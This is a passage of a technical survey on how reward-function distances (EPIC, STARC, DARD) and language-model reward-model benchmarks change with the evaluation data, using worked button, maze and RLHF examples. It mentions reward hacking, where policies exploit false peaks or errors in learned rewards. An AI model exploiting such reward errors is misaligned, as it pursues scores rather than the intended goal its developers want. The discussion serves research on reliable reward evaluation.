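The order is as expected, but the shaped copy should have a distance of zero. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it doesn't because the estimate sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive, and say that this is not a fundamental problem for ranking. But positive noise does not explain why the distance to the negative reward is too small. Independent errors in the estimates of V would explain both discrepancies, because they make any two reward functions look less related and so move every distance towards 1.41.

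Errors of this size could make a harmless candidate with a lot of shaping rank below a faulty one whose V is easier to estimate. The four reward functions in the table were probably too different for this to happen.

Sampling also requires a choice of distribution. Uniform sampling depends on how the state is described, since robot-arm positions that are uniform in the joint angles are not uniform in the position of the tip. Uniform sampling also requires a simulator that can start from any state. Someone who has only rollouts must average over the states in them, so those states again act as a coverage distribution. V is estimated from its own training data, and the estimate is least reliable in states that the fixed policy rarely visits.

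The theory is also weaker in continuous spaces, because the proofs assume finitely many states and actions. Under that assumption, any two norms are within constant factors of each other, but in continuous spaces they may not be. A false peak like Mirage's can be so narrow that it hardly affects an L1 or L2 norm, even though its full height counts in the L∞ norm.

Estimating V takes additional computation for each reward function. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* compares only measures that, unlike VAL, do not require repeatedly learning or evaluating policies.

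### One set of dynamics

A STARC distance applies to a single set of dynamics. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because the method only requires sampling transitions, which can come from the environment where the agent will be deployed. This works if that environment is available before deployment.

They also note that V can come from a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy. This is safe only if one first averages each reward over the next states of the environment of interest. Otherwise, V can include rewards for moves that are impossible in the environment of interest, and two functions that differ only by S'-redistribution no longer have the same canonical version.

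The two-place example shows that a small change in the dynamics can matter a lot. Suppose Right gives a reward of 0 for every impossible move, and a candidate is identical to Right except that it gives 1,000 for impossible moves from the left. While every move succeeds, the STARC distance between them is correctly 0. If one move in ten has the opposite outcome, the candidate's agent stays on the left to collect the 1,000 whenever that happens, and earns nothing under Right. The STARC distance is then 2, the maximum. With equal weight on all eight combinations, the EPIC distance was already 0.91 before the change.

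## Reward models for language models and the responses they are tested on

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write responses that get high scores from the reward model. Many reward models are public, so other developers can use them on language models whose responses are very different from those in the reward model's training data.

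For language models, the prompt is the state, the response is the action and the language model is the policy. The episode ends after one response, so a reward model is a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y. The prompts and responses in the test make up the coverage distribution. Any text can follow any prompt, so impossible transitions are no longer a problem, but a test can include only a tiny part of what a language model could write.

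### Comparing scores within a prompt

When an episode has one step and the potential is zero at the end, shaping subtracts Φ(x) from the score of every response to prompt x. Φ can be any function, so adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt gives an equivalent reward model. Two responses to the same prompt both gain c(x), so the difference between their scores stays the same. As with any shaping, every policy's average reward changes by the same amount.

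The usual way of training reward models also leaves c(x) open. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

A reward model's preference between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores, so a term c(x) that is set by the prompt alone cancels. Two reward models with identical preferences can therefore have very different scores, and a correlation of their raw scores across prompts could be close to zero. Subtracting each prompt's average score first fixes this, and EPIC's canonicalisation does the same when there is only one step.

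This is the wrong approach for selecting responses across prompts. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt score 5 and 4, and two responses to a hard prompt score 3 and 1. The two highest-scoring responses are both to the easy prompt. Adding 3 to both scores for the hard prompt changes no preference within a prompt, but the top two now include one response to each prompt.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this kind of selection with six reward models on a dataset of responses that people had rated from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward scores. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a reward model trained on pairs, so its c(x) contained useful information about which prompts had good responses, even though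 the training loss does not determine c(x).

They also trained matched reward models with and without a term for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without the term ordered more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.12 points lower. So which reward model is better can depend on whether responses are compared within a prompt or across prompts. The rest of this section covers comparisons within prompts.

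### Three uses that reach different responses

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, measures it on a fixed collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Some later tests, including *RMGAP* (2026), also check whether the chosen response outscores each of three rejected ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%. In both formats, the reward model only scores responses collected beforehand.

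In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A response that the language model writes with probability p is among the n with probability at most np, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely. If the test responses come from the same language model, the coverage constant K for the resulting policy is at most n.

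Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples responses, scores them and changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The language model then writes different responses, which the reward model has to score. K has no limit of this kind, because a one-in-a-million response can eventually become the usual one. Developers often penalise the KL divergence from the starting policy to keep the change small. But training can still move the policy towards a false peak in the scores, like Mirage's, even if that peak affects neither the test nor best-of-n.

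### Two reward models that swap places

Suppose the responses to a prompt come in four kinds: clear, rambling, wrong and off-topic. Two hypothetical reward models, A and B, each make one mistake. A scores rambling answers above clear ones, while B scores off-topic answers above wrong ones.

| Response | True reward | A | B | Share, stronger model | Share, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 10% |
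| Correct but rambling | 2 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 10% |
| On topic but wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Off topic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% |

The test draws two responses from one language model and excludes pairs in which both responses are of the same kind. With the stronger model, 64% of draws give two different kinds. A is wrong when a clear answer is paired with a rambling one, which happens in 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30% of draws. That is 30/64 of the test pairs, so A's accuracy is 53%. B is wrong only when both responses are bad in different ways, which happens in 2% of draws, or 2/64 of the test pairs, so its accuracy is 97%. With the weaker model's responses, A's accuracy is 97% and B's is 53%.

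The next table compares these accuracies with the mean true reward that each reward model leads to.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the stronger model's responses | 53% | 97% |
| Accuracy on the weaker model's responses | 97% | 53% |
| Best of 4 from the stronger model | 2.24 | 2.93 |
| Best of 4 from the weaker model | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| Best of 16 from the weaker model | 2.13 | 2.76 |
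| Weaker model, trained until it always gives the top-scoring response | 2 | 3 |

In best-of-4 sampling, the reward model with the higher accuracy on the language model's own responses performs better. For the weaker language model, this no longer holds once n reaches 7. With more draws, the candidates nearly always include a correct answer, so reward model B's errors on bad answers no longer matter. Full training has the same effect. Testing on the policy's starting responses is therefore a good guide when selection is mild, but can mislead when training changes the policy a lot.

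### Early tests of the tests

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy on RewardBench predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 comparisons. In each comparison, they measured the improvement a policy gained from optimising the other reward model as a share of the improvement available from optimising the ground truth.

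Kendall's tau between accuracy and this outcome was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.47 means accuracy orders about 73% of the pairs correctly. For mathematics prompts, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n outcome on the same kind of prompt, but only 0.15 with the PPO outcome. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts may influence each other during PPO.

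Wen and colleagues also replaced the test responses with responses from a single language model. For PPO, responses from the policy's own starting model gave the highest rank correlation, 0.65, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original responses and between 0.53 and 0.60 for three other language models. For best-of-n, responses from the starting model gave the lowest rank correlation, 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original responses. Wen and colleagues conclude that testing on the policy's own responses may not be necessary.

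This conclusion may not apply to reward models with different kinds of errors. Flipping random labels probably makes a reward model worse on all kinds of responses, so there is little reason to expect the models' ranking to depend on where the responses come from. In the A and B example, the ranking changes because A and B make mistakes on different responses.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes as the outcome. They had nine public reward models each label pairs of responses from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained a copy of that model on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs rather than from the responses of a changing policy. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, cast 12,190 votes.

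The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model's rating was 1178. Each rating has a 95% interval of about ten points either way, so many neighbouring ranks are uncertain, but some differences are clear. In the InternLM2 series, the 20-billion-parameter reward model was better than the 7-billion-parameter one at telling correct responses from incorrect ones (63% against 60%), but the smaller model produced the better policy, with a rating of 1204 against 1173.

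Accuracy on human preferences best predicted the ratings, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metrics and prompt categories, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but this does not show that reward models with higher scores are generally worse. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, and restricting the range of scores in this way weakens a correlation. Another possible cause is that developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark.

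### Matching the reward model to the policy

A year later, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, with mostly unpublished human prompts and responses from 20 language models. The paper checked the benchmark against best-of-n and PPO, using Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, as the policy in both.

The best-of-16 experiment covered 113 reward models on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average task score was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for best-of-n, although the wide range of reward models makes a high correlation easier to get.

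For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores on nine sets of tasks. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good policies. Outside this group, some reward models with higher benchmark scores gave much worse policies. Malik and colleagues found two kinds of mismatch behind this. Some of these reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than on a Tulu model, while others had been trained only on Skywork, a dataset whose prompts differ from the ones used for PPO.

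The mismatch in base models is surprisingly small, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same Llama base model. Someone who chose a reward model by its benchmark score could easily end up with this mismatch, because among the 8-billion-parameter reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the best one built on Llama Instruct scored 72.8 and the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2. They therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of using the reward model as it is.

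The best-of-16 responses came from the same Tulu model, and the benchmark scores still predicted the best-of-16 results well. So the mismatched reward models probably score Tulu's starting responses adequately but fail on responses that appear during training. The experiment doesn't establish this because it used only one starting policy. Distinguishing a poor match from a reward model that is bad for PPO would also require training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for the preferences of individual users, also checks its rankings with a single small policy. Using one policy makes the comparison between reward models fair but can't show whether another policy would change their order.

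The choice of prompts can also change which reward model scores higher. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model on Skywork data and another on Tulu data, both starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Tulu-trained model scored higher on prompts that test factual accuracy (74.3% to 62.9%), but the Skywork-trained model scored higher on prompts that test whether a response stays on topic (93.7% to 71.3%). Each set has almost 500 prompts, and both gaps are far larger than sampling error.

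The source of the responses can also favour particular reward models. On 977 prompts with responses from eight language models, reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. A test in which most chosen responses come from Llama models could therefore overrate reward models built on Llama. This is one reason the benchmark mixes responses from many sources.

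### Why the best reward model depends on the starting policy

The clearest change of order comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues' *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They trained five reward models from the same language model with the same method, varying only how many of the training prompts came with response pairs from the policy itself. The remaining prompts had pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth and labelled all the pairs.

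| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

Nine of the ten pairs of reward models change order between the two tests, so Kendall's tau is −0.8. All five models have the same size, base model and training method, so these can't explain the changes. Each model does relatively well on the kind of responses it was trained on. This probably causes rank changes whenever a benchmark contains reward models with different training data.

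Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained the policy badly and tended to cause reward hacking. Either low accuracy on the policy's responses or low reward variance could explain this, because the reward models in the table that are more accurate on those responses also have higher reward variance. Reward variance is how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to the same prompt, measured after putting all the reward models on a common scale.

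To separate accuracy from reward variance, the experiment included an artificial reward model that shrinks the differences between ground-truth scores without changing their order. It is 100% accurate on any responses, but its variance is only 0.111. A policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative sign depends heavily on the artificial reward model, but the experiment does show that high accuracy alone is not enough for fast improvement.

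They also prove that, under standard training, a given improvement takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance for the starting policy. When V is small, likely responses get nearly equal scores, so training has little basis for favoring one over another.

The best reward model can depend on the starting policy. Suppose two responses are equally good. One reward model gives 1 to the first response and 0 to everything else, and another gives 1 to the second response and 0 to everything else. For a policy that writes the first response with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.0001, the reward variances are 0.16 and 0.0001, and the lower bound on training time is about twelve times as large for the second reward model. If the two probabilities were swapped, the policy would learn faster from the second reward model. A benchmark that gives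 each reward model a single score cannot show this dependence on the policy.

Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. Which reward model increased true reward the most depended on the starting policy, and the most accurate one was not always best. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but did not produce the best policy because the model was also inaccurate.

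### Errors that matter to the policy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, adjusts accuracy to the policy with a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, because training generally makes such responses less likely anyway. In the earlier example, the stronger model's responses average 2.2 under B, so B's confusion between wrong and off-topic answers no longer counts. A's preference for rambling answers still counts, because A gives them a 3 and the model's average under A is 2.

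The measure was tested with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations were all below 0.4 and some were negative. The trends were similar when accuracy was measured on RewardBench 2 and when a different ground truth was used. Giving more weight to responses that the policy is likely to write did not consistently help.

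That is a little surprising, because the paper also proves that errors on sufficiently unlikely responses have almost no effect on training. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt, and it requires the affected responses to be exponentially less likely as training gets longer. A short training run may therefore be closer to best-of-n than to full optimisation, in which case the starting responses are more informative.

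A reward model's errors can help training even when they concern likely responses. If a mediocre response is common and the best one is rare, training on the true reward can first concentrate the policy on the mediocre response and keep it there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this. Ranking reward models by accuracy can therefore give a different order than ranking them by training results, even when the test has exactly the right responses.

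### Scoring the responses written during training

Checking the scores during training avoids having to guess which responses training will reach. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this on tasks with an answer key, comparing two rewards on 25,600 answers per run from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, as training changes its answers. The reward proposed in the paper predicted the probability that an answer was correct about twice as closely as the alternative, and its average never rose above the model's true accuracy. It also ranked answers to the same question better, but this helped in only a minority of updates, because both rewards gave almost no usable signal on the other groups of answers.

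*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models used as reward models, some of which judge responses directly while others reason first. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests, but training with the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The researchers hypothesize that the reasoning judges become less reliable as the policy's responses change. However, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the ground truth was itself a learned model that could have become less reliable on the new responses.

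### Model size, retraining and noisy labels

Public reward models differ in size, base model, training data and training method, so a change in their ranking is hard to attribute to the test responses. Size alone explains little, since in the experiment by Frick and colleagues the reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated policy and one with 8 billion produced the second-highest.

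*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference datasets other than those they were trained on, and finds that the prompts, response sources and labelling instructions all change together. For example, one of its harmlessness datasets is labelled according to which response is safer, while another is labelled using several criteria for responsible AI. A reward model that drops in rank between the two may be worse at judging unfamiliar responses, or it may have learned a different definition of harmlessness.

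Most of the training experiments also use a reward model in place of human judgement. Razin and colleagues rely mainly on ArmoRM, as do Shang and colleagues. When Frick and colleagues used ArmoRM to train a policy, human voters ranked that policy fifth out of nine. Some apparent errors of the other reward models could therefore be errors of ArmoRM, and a reward model trained on data similar to ArmoRM's could look better than it is.

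Retraining can also change how reward models rank against each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models from repeated runs of the same training configuration disagreed about which response was better in 15% to 19% of pairs. Two reward models can disagree this often and still have the same overall accuracy, if each is right on half of the disputed pairs. But if one test happens to contain more of the disputed pairs that the first model gets right, and another contains more that the second gets right, their ranking will reverse between the tests even without a lasting difference between the methods that produced them.

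## How to make a ranking hold across distributions

The table groups the main cases by how changing the evaluation data affected the distances and the candidates' ranking, and gives the most likely cause.

| Case | Distances | Order | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, EPIC | Change by up to 2.7 times | Changes | The candidates err on different buttons |
| PointMaze, learned rewards, EPIC | Change by less than 2 times | Stays the same | Most candidates are far apart |
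| PointMaze, Mirage, EPIC | 0.017 on random data, 0.397 on mixed | Changes | Few rollouts reach the error |
| PointMaze, Jail data, EPIC | Regress goes from 0.036 to 0.705 | Changes | The true reward hardly varies |
| Reacher, Regress and Pref, DARD | Grow about fourfold | Stays the same and matches the returns | DARD's averages stay close to the data |
| Reacher, Regress and Pref, EPIC | Change by less than 4% | Stays the same but contradicts the returns | Errors on impossible transitions hide the effect of the data |
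| Logs from a grid, SRRD | Between 0.57 and 0.64 | No ranking tested | Missing rewards leave shaping in every distance |
| Five language reward models, accuracy | Changes by up to 17.5 points | Nine of ten pairs swap | The models trained on different responses |

Only some of these problems require different data. The buttons, Mirage and the language reward models need data from the places where the candidates make errors. One can identify a dataset like Jail before measuring any candidate, because the true reward barely varies on it. In Reacher, the solution was a different metric, and someone who checked only whether distances stayed similar across distributions would have kept the worse one.

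### How far can the order move?

Suppose the canonical rewards stay fixed and only the coverage distribution changes. Let K be the largest factor by which any transition is more common in the new data than in the old, and K' the largest factor in the other direction. (K here compares two sets of data instead of a policy with its data.) The correlation ρ between a candidate and the true reward then obeys

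1 − ρ²(new) ≤ K K' × (1 − ρ²(old)).

The proof follows from the fact that 1 − ρ² is the share of the true reward's variance left unexplained by the best straight-line fit on the candidate's values.

1. Take the line that fits best on the old data. On the new data, each squared error counts at most K times as much, so the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of K. The best line for the new data can only do better.
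2. By the same argument in reverse, the variance of the true reward shrinks by at most a factor of K'.
3. Dividing the error by the variance gives the bound.

In the four-button example, going from random data to the equal mixture gives K = 0.475/0.25 = 1.9 and K' = 0.25/0.13 = 1.92, so the factor is about 3.7. Going from random to expert data gives 2.8 × 25 = 70. Because 1 − ρ² cannot exceed 1, a factor of 70 is informative only for candidates whose correlation is above 0.993. Even a factor of 3.7 requires a correlation above 0.85, and X, the closest candidate on random data, has a correlation of 0.8. The bound is therefore uninformative for all three candidates in both cases.

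This approach works better for rankings because every candidate's correlation involves the same variance of the true reward, which cancels when comparing two candidates. A candidate with a positive correlation is certain to stay closer to the true reward than another candidate if the other's 1 − ρ² is more than K K' times as large. For a Pearson distance D, 1 − ρ² = 4D²(1 − D²).

On random data, this ratio is 2.05 for Y and X. As expert presses gradually replace random ones, K K' stays below 2.05 until the expert's share reaches 28%. X actually stays closer than Y up to a share of about 45%, so the guarantee is conservative but usable.

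On random data in PointMaze, the distances that Gleave and colleagues measured differ by a factor of 47 between AIRL SO and Pref, 3.7 between Pref and Regress, and 1.1 between the two AIRL rewards. The ranking of the first pair could hold under a large change of data, but the ranking of the last pair could hold under hardly any. These ratios don't explain the stability they observed, because their canonical rewards changed along with the data. In a continuous maze, two policies can also produce rollouts with so little overlap that K or K' is infinite.

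### Fixing the canonicalisation

Holding the canonical rewards fixed means using one distribution for EPIC's averages and another for its correlation, which Skalse and colleagues warn against. The stability bound does not use the results that fail when the distributions differ, so the warning matters mainly to someone who also wants EPIC's regret bound.

VAL, the STARC canonicalisation that subtracts the value of a fixed policy, avoids the conflict. Skalse and colleagues show that a valid canonicalisation stays valid when a constant is subtracted to make its mean on the data zero. One can therefore fix VAL's policy, vary the coverage data and compute the Pearson distance on each dataset. In a finite environment, each of these distances is a STARC metric if the data include every state-action pair. DARD's averages also stay fixed when the rollouts change.

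EPIC uses one distribution for the averages in the canonicalisation and another, the coverage distribution, for the correlation. The effect of each choice is worth measuring separately. Combining three distributions for the averages with three for the correlation gives nine distances per candidate, and comparing them shows whether a change in the ranking comes from the canonicalisation or from the coverage. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

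### Mixtures and the largest distance

If a source supplies a share w of a mixture, the mixture contains every transition at least w times as often as that source does. Mixing can therefore raise a policy's coverage constant by at most a factor of 1/w. For Z, the constant rises from 4 on random data to 7.7 on the equal mixture, which is a small drawback compared with the benefit of covering what the expert does.

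But a mixture limits only one of the two factors in the stability bound. For a move from the equal mixture to the expert's data, K is 1.5 but K' is 13, because the expert rarely presses c and d. A pooled mixture also can't reveal an error like Mirage's if none of its sources reveals it.

One can measure a candidate's distance on several distributions and keep the largest, instead of mixing the data. The largest distance is still a pseudometric. The triangle inequality holds on the distribution where reward functions A and C are farthest apart, and the distances from A to B and from B to C on that distribution are no larger than their maxima across all the distributions.

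For the buttons, the largest distances over the three datasets are 0.493 for Y, 0.775 for Z and 0.841 for X. The order by regret, from lowest to highest, is Y, X, Z. Ranking by largest distance therefore finds the best candidate, but someone who could not use Y would choose Z and lose everything. Averaging the three distances gives the right order (0.363 for Y, 0.523 for X and 0.616 for Z), but without the mixture, Z's average is 0.002 lower than X's.

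In PointMaze, the results depend heavily on which distributions are in the list. The table gives the largest EPIC distances, in thousandths, calculated from Gleave and colleagues' results.

| Reward function | Random, expert and mixed | All seven distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Regress | 35.8 | 705 |
| Pref | 100 | 463 |
| Mirage | 397 | 397 |
| AIRL SO | 572 | 713 |
| AIRL SA | 930 | 930 |

With the three ordinary kinds of rollouts, Mirage ranks third, behind the two good candidates. Adding the four deliberately bad distributions moves it to first, because they make Regress and Pref look very bad but reveal nothing about Mirage. Someone who added these distributions as a precaution would therefore choose a reward function that trains a bad agent.

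The distance on two datasets combined can also be larger than the largest distance on either one. Suppose one dataset contains only buttons a and b, the other contains only c and d, and a candidate assigns a, b, c and d rewards of 1, 0, 3 and 2. It orders the buttons correctly within each dataset, so both distances are 0. On the pooled data its distance is 0.894, and its agent presses c and loses 2. Anyone using the largest distance should therefore include the pooled data as one of the distributions. There seems to be no published test of whether using the largest distance ranks learned reward functions better than using a single broad mixture.

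### Rollouts from agents trained on the candidates

A more direct way to cover the places that matter is to train an agent briefly on each candidate reward function and add its rollouts to the data. In the button example, the agent trained on X presses b, the one trained on Y presses a, and the one trained on Z presses d. Suppose these three agents supply half of the data in equal parts, and either the expert or the random agent supplies the other half.

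| Candidate | Regret | With expert data | With random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.422 | 0.322 |
| Y | 0 | 0.341 | 0.485 |
| Z | 3 | 0.840 | 0.826 |

Both versions reveal the flaw in Z, which looked much better than X on the expert's data alone. Only the version with expert data also ranks Y above X. Each agent supplies a sixth of the data, so the coverage constant for any candidate's own policy is at most 6 in this one-step task, compared with 100 for Z's policy on the expert's data alone.

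This guarantee requires agents that behave like the fully trained ones, and briefly trained agents may not. Random exploration rarely reaches Mirage's false peak, so an agent in early training might not find it either. Longer training makes the method safer but uses up much of the time that direct comparison saves.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar recommendation, to use rollouts with qualitatively different behaviour from partially trained agents. Its main text describes agents trained with different reward functions, but according to its appendix, the agents that produced the study's rollouts all trained on the task's own measure of success. The study therefore does not test data from agents trained on the candidate reward functions, and there seems to be no published comparison of rankings with and without such data.

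For language models, one can sometimes estimate where training would lead without doing any. If training penalises the KL divergence from the starting model with strength β, the best policy makes a response more likely by the factor

exp(r/β) / (average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses to the prompt),

where r is the response's score. The largest such factor is K for that candidate's policy, relative to data from the starting model. For Z, with the expert as the starting policy, it is 3.3 when β is 1 and 44 when β is 0.25. The same evaluation data can thus be adequate for gentle training and poor for stronger training. An estimate from samples misses any high-scoring response that the sample lacks, so it is likely to be too low.

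*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves a related bound for two policies trained in this way, one on the true reward and one on a candidate. If the two rewards differ by at most ε after a constant shift, then for responses sampled from the true reward's policy, the average ratio of their probability under that policy to their probability under the candidate's policy is at most exp(2ε/β). Using this bound requires knowing ε, the largest error in the candidate reward, which is usually what one is trying to find out.

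### Searching for disagreements

Comparing candidates with each other doesn't require the true reward, so one can search many states for those where the candidates differ most and query the true reward only there. In the button example, X, Y and Z give d scores of 0, 2 and 4, while their scores for every other button differ by at most 1. The search therefore selects d, which rarely appears in the expert's data.

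The transitions the search finds are useful as a list of errors but make poor coverage data. If half of the data were presses of d and half random presses, the distances would be 0.229 for X, 0.609 for Y and 0.889 for Z. X would rank first by a wide margin, although Y is the better choice. The search selects for disagreement, and disagreement about a bad action often has no effect on what the trained agent does.

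The search also needs to be restricted to states that an agent can reach, because otherwise it would probably return impossible ones, such as teleporting balls. Even with this restriction, it can't reveal errors that all the candidates share. Disagreement search seems well suited to finding a Mirage among candidates with different training, but no published work appears to test whether it improves a ranking.

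### Measures that use only the order

Range restriction changes a Pearson distance even when the mistakes are the same. A measure that looks only at the order of rollouts avoids this. Muslimani and colleagues propose one, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of rollouts, or of probability distributions over rollouts, and one then checks which of each pair has the higher expected return under the reward function. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

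(P − Q) / √((P + Q + T₁)(P + Q + T₂)).

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and T₂ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In one example, a car can drive safely (a return of 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). Driving with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function matches people's preferences on the other five pairs of options, so the rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Setting the return for a crash below −90 would correct the ranking.

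The coefficient can be computed without a ground-truth reward function, which is an advantage over the distances. Positive rescaling of the reward never changes it. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping is also guaranteed to leave it unchanged if and only if the rollouts in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping can similarly change episode return correlation when starting states vary.

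It still depends on which rollouts the person ranks. The table shows it applied to the buttons, with pairs of presses drawn from each dataset and ranked by the true reward.

| Candidate | Random data | Expert data | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.67 | −0.82 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Z | 0 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

The ranking is X, Y, Z on random data and Y, Z, X on expert data, as with EPIC. On the mixture it is Y, Z, X, while EPIC gives the correct ranking of Y, X, Z. Using only the order removes the effect of scale, but which mistakes affect the ranking still depends on the data.

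Muslimani and colleagues tested how many rollouts a person has to rank. They scored 54 reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water, and compared the scores from small samples with those from 1,200 rollouts. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 rollouts, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. If there were no ties, 0.83 would mean that about 9% of the pairs of reward functions were ranked in the opposite order. All the samples had the same mix of poor, middling and good rollouts, so the test measures sampling error, not the effect of changing the data source.

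They also asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions. The participants picked the reward function that trained the better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Most of the choices were easy given a reasonable score, because in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one reward function averaged 30 to 52 steps per episode without hunger, while agents trained on the other averaged fewer than 2. The ranking of rollouts also came from the task's own measure of success instead of a person's judgement.

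*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient from reward tuning to reward learning. If a reward function is tuned to score well on a set of ranked rollouts, a fair evaluation needs different rollouts, preferably from a different source.

### A perfectly stable measure can be useless

A measure can be stable across datasets without containing any information about the reward functions. For example, assigning every candidate a distance of 0.5 gives the same result on any dataset, and ranking candidates alphabetically gives a Kendall's tau of 1 between any two datasets.

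Real measures can be stable for similarly bad reasons, as EPIC was in Reacher and SRRD was on sparse logs.

A measure should therefore also pass tests with known answers. A shaped copy of the true reward should have a distance near 0, and the negative of the true reward should have a distance near 1. These two tests are easy, so a third should use a candidate with a planted error, such as a false peak in a place the agent could reach but the expert avoids. The constant measure fails all three tests, and a sensible measure evaluated on narrow data fails the third.

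### What to report

The right evaluation data depend on how the reward function will be used. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing average rewards on held-out prompts misses differences among the highest rewards, which affect optimisation more. It compares the whole distribution of each reward model's standardised scores every 300 training steps. This can reveal a false peak in the scores, but it does not show which response got which score, so it needs to be paired with a correlation or a ranking. On the random button data, for example, X has exactly the same distribution of scores as the true reward, even though it swaps the two best buttons.

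A useful report on a comparison would cover the following steps.

1. Name the use before measuring anything. Training an agent to its optimum, picking the best of a few responses and accepting every candidate below a threshold all require different evidence. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* suggests using distances for a first screening before training, which is less demanding because the shortlist can include a few bad candidates.
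2. Fix the canonicalisation and describe it, including the distributions or transition model behind its averages. For EPIC, repeat the main result with averages taken from each dataset, to see whether the choice matters.
3. Choose the distributions in advance. A reasonable list has random rollouts, expert rollouts, runs in which the two policies take turns, rollouts from agents trained briefly on each candidate, and the pool of all of these. Choosing the list afterwards makes it too easy to get the preferred winner, as the averages for the buttons show. Give the standard deviation of the true reward on each dataset.
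4. Include the tests with known answers, and drop any combination of metric and data that fails them.
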